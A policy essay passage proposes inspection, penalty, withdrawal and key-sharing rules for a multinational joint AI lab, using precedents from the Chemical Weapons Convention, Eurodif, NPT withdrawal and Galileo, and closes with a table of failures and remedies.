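Governments have had reason to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The OPCW did investigate in Syria, but through missions set up for the purpose rather than challenge inspections. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains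 that these missions rest on the director-general's general authority.

In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that a rare toxin had killed Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. They chose the milder procedure, a request for clarification. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows that they sent the request on 5 March and that Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten days allowed. On 4 May, 60 days after the request, France sent another letter about the exchange.

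A challenge inspection might have achieved little. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that the poison probably came from an ordinary laboratory, which could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. An accusing state also has to explain its suspicions, which may expose its spies, and an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused. The accused may also retaliate. When 45 states asked Russia in 2021 to explain an earlier poisoning of Navalny, Russia responded with its own accusations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

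No member state has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 29 years. The right may still deter cheating, but it is hard to tell, and the arrangements for using it have deteriorated. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 member states had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies for inspectors.

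A joint lab could avoid this by requiring each member to make one challenge a year, whether or not it suspects anything. A request would no longer imply an accusation, and the lab would discover practical problems, such as a missing visa or a broken door lock, during a drill. Nine inspections would take about a month if each lasted 84 hours, the convention's normal limit. Members could pay for extra inspections and get the money back if they found a violation. The convention discourages abuse in a similar way, by letting the council consider charging the accuser for the inspection.

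Engineers can't decide for the members how many inspections are enough. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each government had based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist.

### A faster timetable and automatic penalties

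Under the convention's rules, a host would have at least five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. It could retrain a model in two days, then use it, delete it and alter the logs before the inspectors entered. A joint lab can start an inspection sooner because its inspectors are already in the building.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Suggested rule for a joint lab |
|---|---|---|
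| Preserve the evidence | The accused state records vehicles leaving the site, starting within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival | The lab freezes all logs and stored model versions within an hour of the request |
| Vote to block | Within 12 hours | Within 12 hours |
| Give access | Within 108 hours of arrival | Within 24 hours of the request |
| Finish inspecting | Within 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more | The same |
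| Deliver a first report | Within 72 hours of the inspectors' return | Within 72 hours of the end of the inspection |

Inspectors under the convention may check freight leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. A joint lab would have to search people as well, because a drive that holds the weights fits in a pocket.

If a member still has no access after a day, the common inspectorate should inspect on its behalf. If the lab keeps the inspectorate out too, then from the third day it should stop using the disputed version and return to the last one that members examined. The ministries would lose some quality but still have a model to use. From the seventh day, the lab should stop running the model altogether unless six members vote to keep it running.

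A member could also withdraw its key share, but blocking decryption takes four members. That threshold seems right, because one aggrieved government shouldn't be able to switch off a model that nine rely on.

Daley also wants a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or a temporary loss of market access. He cautions that if members learn of a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the news comes too late to serve as a warning.

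The early penalties should take effect without a vote. According to Meduza, only the UN Security Council could impose binding measures on Russia over chemical weapons, and Russia has a veto there. The penalties should also be easy to lift. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, after a change of government.

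A large contributor can weaken inspections without refusing any, by not paying its dues. In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States hadn't paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Members of a joint lab could deposit $40 million at the start, enough to keep twenty well-paid inspectors at work through two years of arrears.

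### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

Iran spent more than a decade in a dispute over Eurodif, a joint project it had helped to pay for. France set up Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to enrich uranium in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake. Iran held the stake through Sofidif, a company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, and a French state body owned the rest.

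The Shah's government also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion for the plant. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the plant's enriched uranium for the reactors it planned to build. It had no right to the technology, which France kept to itself.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. Eurodif wanted compensation for the lost orders and asked French courts to freeze the money France owed Iran. In 1984 France's highest court ruled that state immunity did not automatically protect that money, because it was part of the same commercial deal. When Iran revived its programme and asked for uranium, France refused. France began repaying the loan in 1986, and the two governments settled in 1991. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant. It has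 since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

Iran broke its contracts first, and France had security reasons for refusing. But the agreement made the dispute harder to settle, because France had the plant, the uranium and the borrowed money on its territory, and French courts heard the case. A joint lab should keep its reserve fund outside the host state and send each dispute to arbitrators in a country that is not a party to it.

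The treaty should also say what happens when a member's government changes. A new government could have six months to confirm the country's membership, during which it would keep its vote but get no new access to the model. When a member leaves, someone else may take over its share, as Iran took over Sweden's share in the uranium enrichment consortium Eurodif. The other members should have to approve the new holder.

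Resolving disputes quickly matters even more for an AI lab. The Eurodif dispute lasted about 12 years, and a lab that finishes a new model every three months would produce 48 in that time. By the time a member won its case, the model it had asked to inspect would be obsolete. Arbitrators should therefore rule within 60 days, and the member should keep its routine inspection rights until they do.

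### When a member leaves

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has one, but North Korea exploited a gap in it. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A joint lab's treaty should say that a member that suspends its withdrawal must give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

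Twelve months' notice would give the lab time to replace the member's money and staff. The member's access to the newest model should end the day the notice arrives, because a government about to become a rival could otherwise spend those months collecting transcripts. It could also collect them before giving notice, so the usual limits on how much data each member takes out have to be strict enough to guard against a member that is secretly planning to leave.

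The lab can close a former member's test account in minutes, but cancelling its key share takes more care. The remaining eight members replace their shares, but the old ones still work with each other. At least four of the eight must destroy their old shares, leaving no more than five, including the former member's. If that member hosts the encrypted standby copy, the lab should build a new one elsewhere under a new key. The former member may keep the old file but won't be able to open it.

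The eight remaining members also have to choose a threshold. If they keep it at six, any three members can block decryption. If they lower it to five, it still takes four to block it.

If four of nine members left on the same day with their shares, the other five could not unlock the stored weights. The secure enclave that runs the model would still hold the decrypted weights, so the treaty should let the remaining members have the enclave re-encrypt them under a new key before it shuts down.

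Under Forethought's draft, the lab owns the models, so a departing member could claim money rather than the models' weights. Suppose a member paid $55 million towards training a model, and the treaty required the lab to write off each model's cost evenly over a year. If the member left nine months after the model was finished, it would get back a quarter of its payment, or $13.75 million. A member that left on good terms could instead keep sending requests to that model, with the safeguards on.

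A member that leaves may get nothing if no rule sets out what it is entitled to. Britain invested about £1.2 billion in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. When it left the EU, it lost the prospect of using Galileo's encrypted government service and did not get the money back. The EU also moved a backup security centre from England to Spain.

When a member leaves, staff who go home take their knowledge of the lab's methods with them, and the former member has little reason to keep those methods secret. That knowledge becomes less useful over time. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, after 16 months the methods they know will need four times as much computing as the lab's latest ones. The lab should still try to keep these staff. It should employ them directly, so that their contracts don't end when their government leaves, and the host should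 guarantee their residence. The lab would move them away from the weights until it had vetted them again. National inspectors work for their governments, so they should leave at once, and the lab should fix every bypass they knew about.

None of these measures can take back a national copy. The remaining members can stop sending updates and train a better model, but the old copy will be as useful for designing a weapon as it was when they handed it over. Anyone drafting a treaty that grants such copies should assume that some members will eventually leave and keep theirs.

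### When the host shuts the others out

If the host locks out its partners, as Washington locked out foreign customers in June 2026, the other members should treat it as having left the lab that day, even though it still holds the building. They would withhold approval for the host's machines, so that the enclaves erase the weights within a week, and unlock the standby copy abroad. They would then issue new shares without the host and pay for extra chips from the reserve fund.

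The remaining eight members need to agree on this in advance, because six of them have to take part in unlocking the standby copy. If the other Five Eyes countries among Forethought's proposed founding members sided with the United States, the other four could still withhold approval, which would stop the host's model if the enclaves held. But they couldn't unlock the standby copy to get a model of their own.

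### Failures, first signs and remedies

| Failure | First sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lab stalls an inspection | A day passes without access | Send the common inspectorate, then return to the last examined version |
| The lab hides too much | Its alternative test doesn't answer the question | Let a common inspector see what it is hiding |
| A member harasses the lab | Repeated extra requests with no evidence | Charge it the full cost |
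| Someone secretly alters the model | A fingerprint doesn't match, or logs have a gap | Freeze the logs, restore the examined version and repeat the tests |
| A large contributor stops paying | A late instalment | Pay inspectors from the deposit and suspend the contributor's vote |
| A member prepares to leave | More queries than usual, or staff called home | Enforce the data limits and check who holds key shares |
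| One member leaves | Formal notice | Close its accounts, issue new shares and destroy old ones |
| Several members leave together | Joint threats to withdraw | Encrypt the weights again before the model shuts down |
| A former member keeps a national copy | It refuses inspectors or asks for no more updates | No full remedy; stop updates and train a successor |
| The host shuts the others out | Refused visas, or foreign staff moved off key posts | Withhold approval, unlock the standby copy and exclude the host from the new shares |
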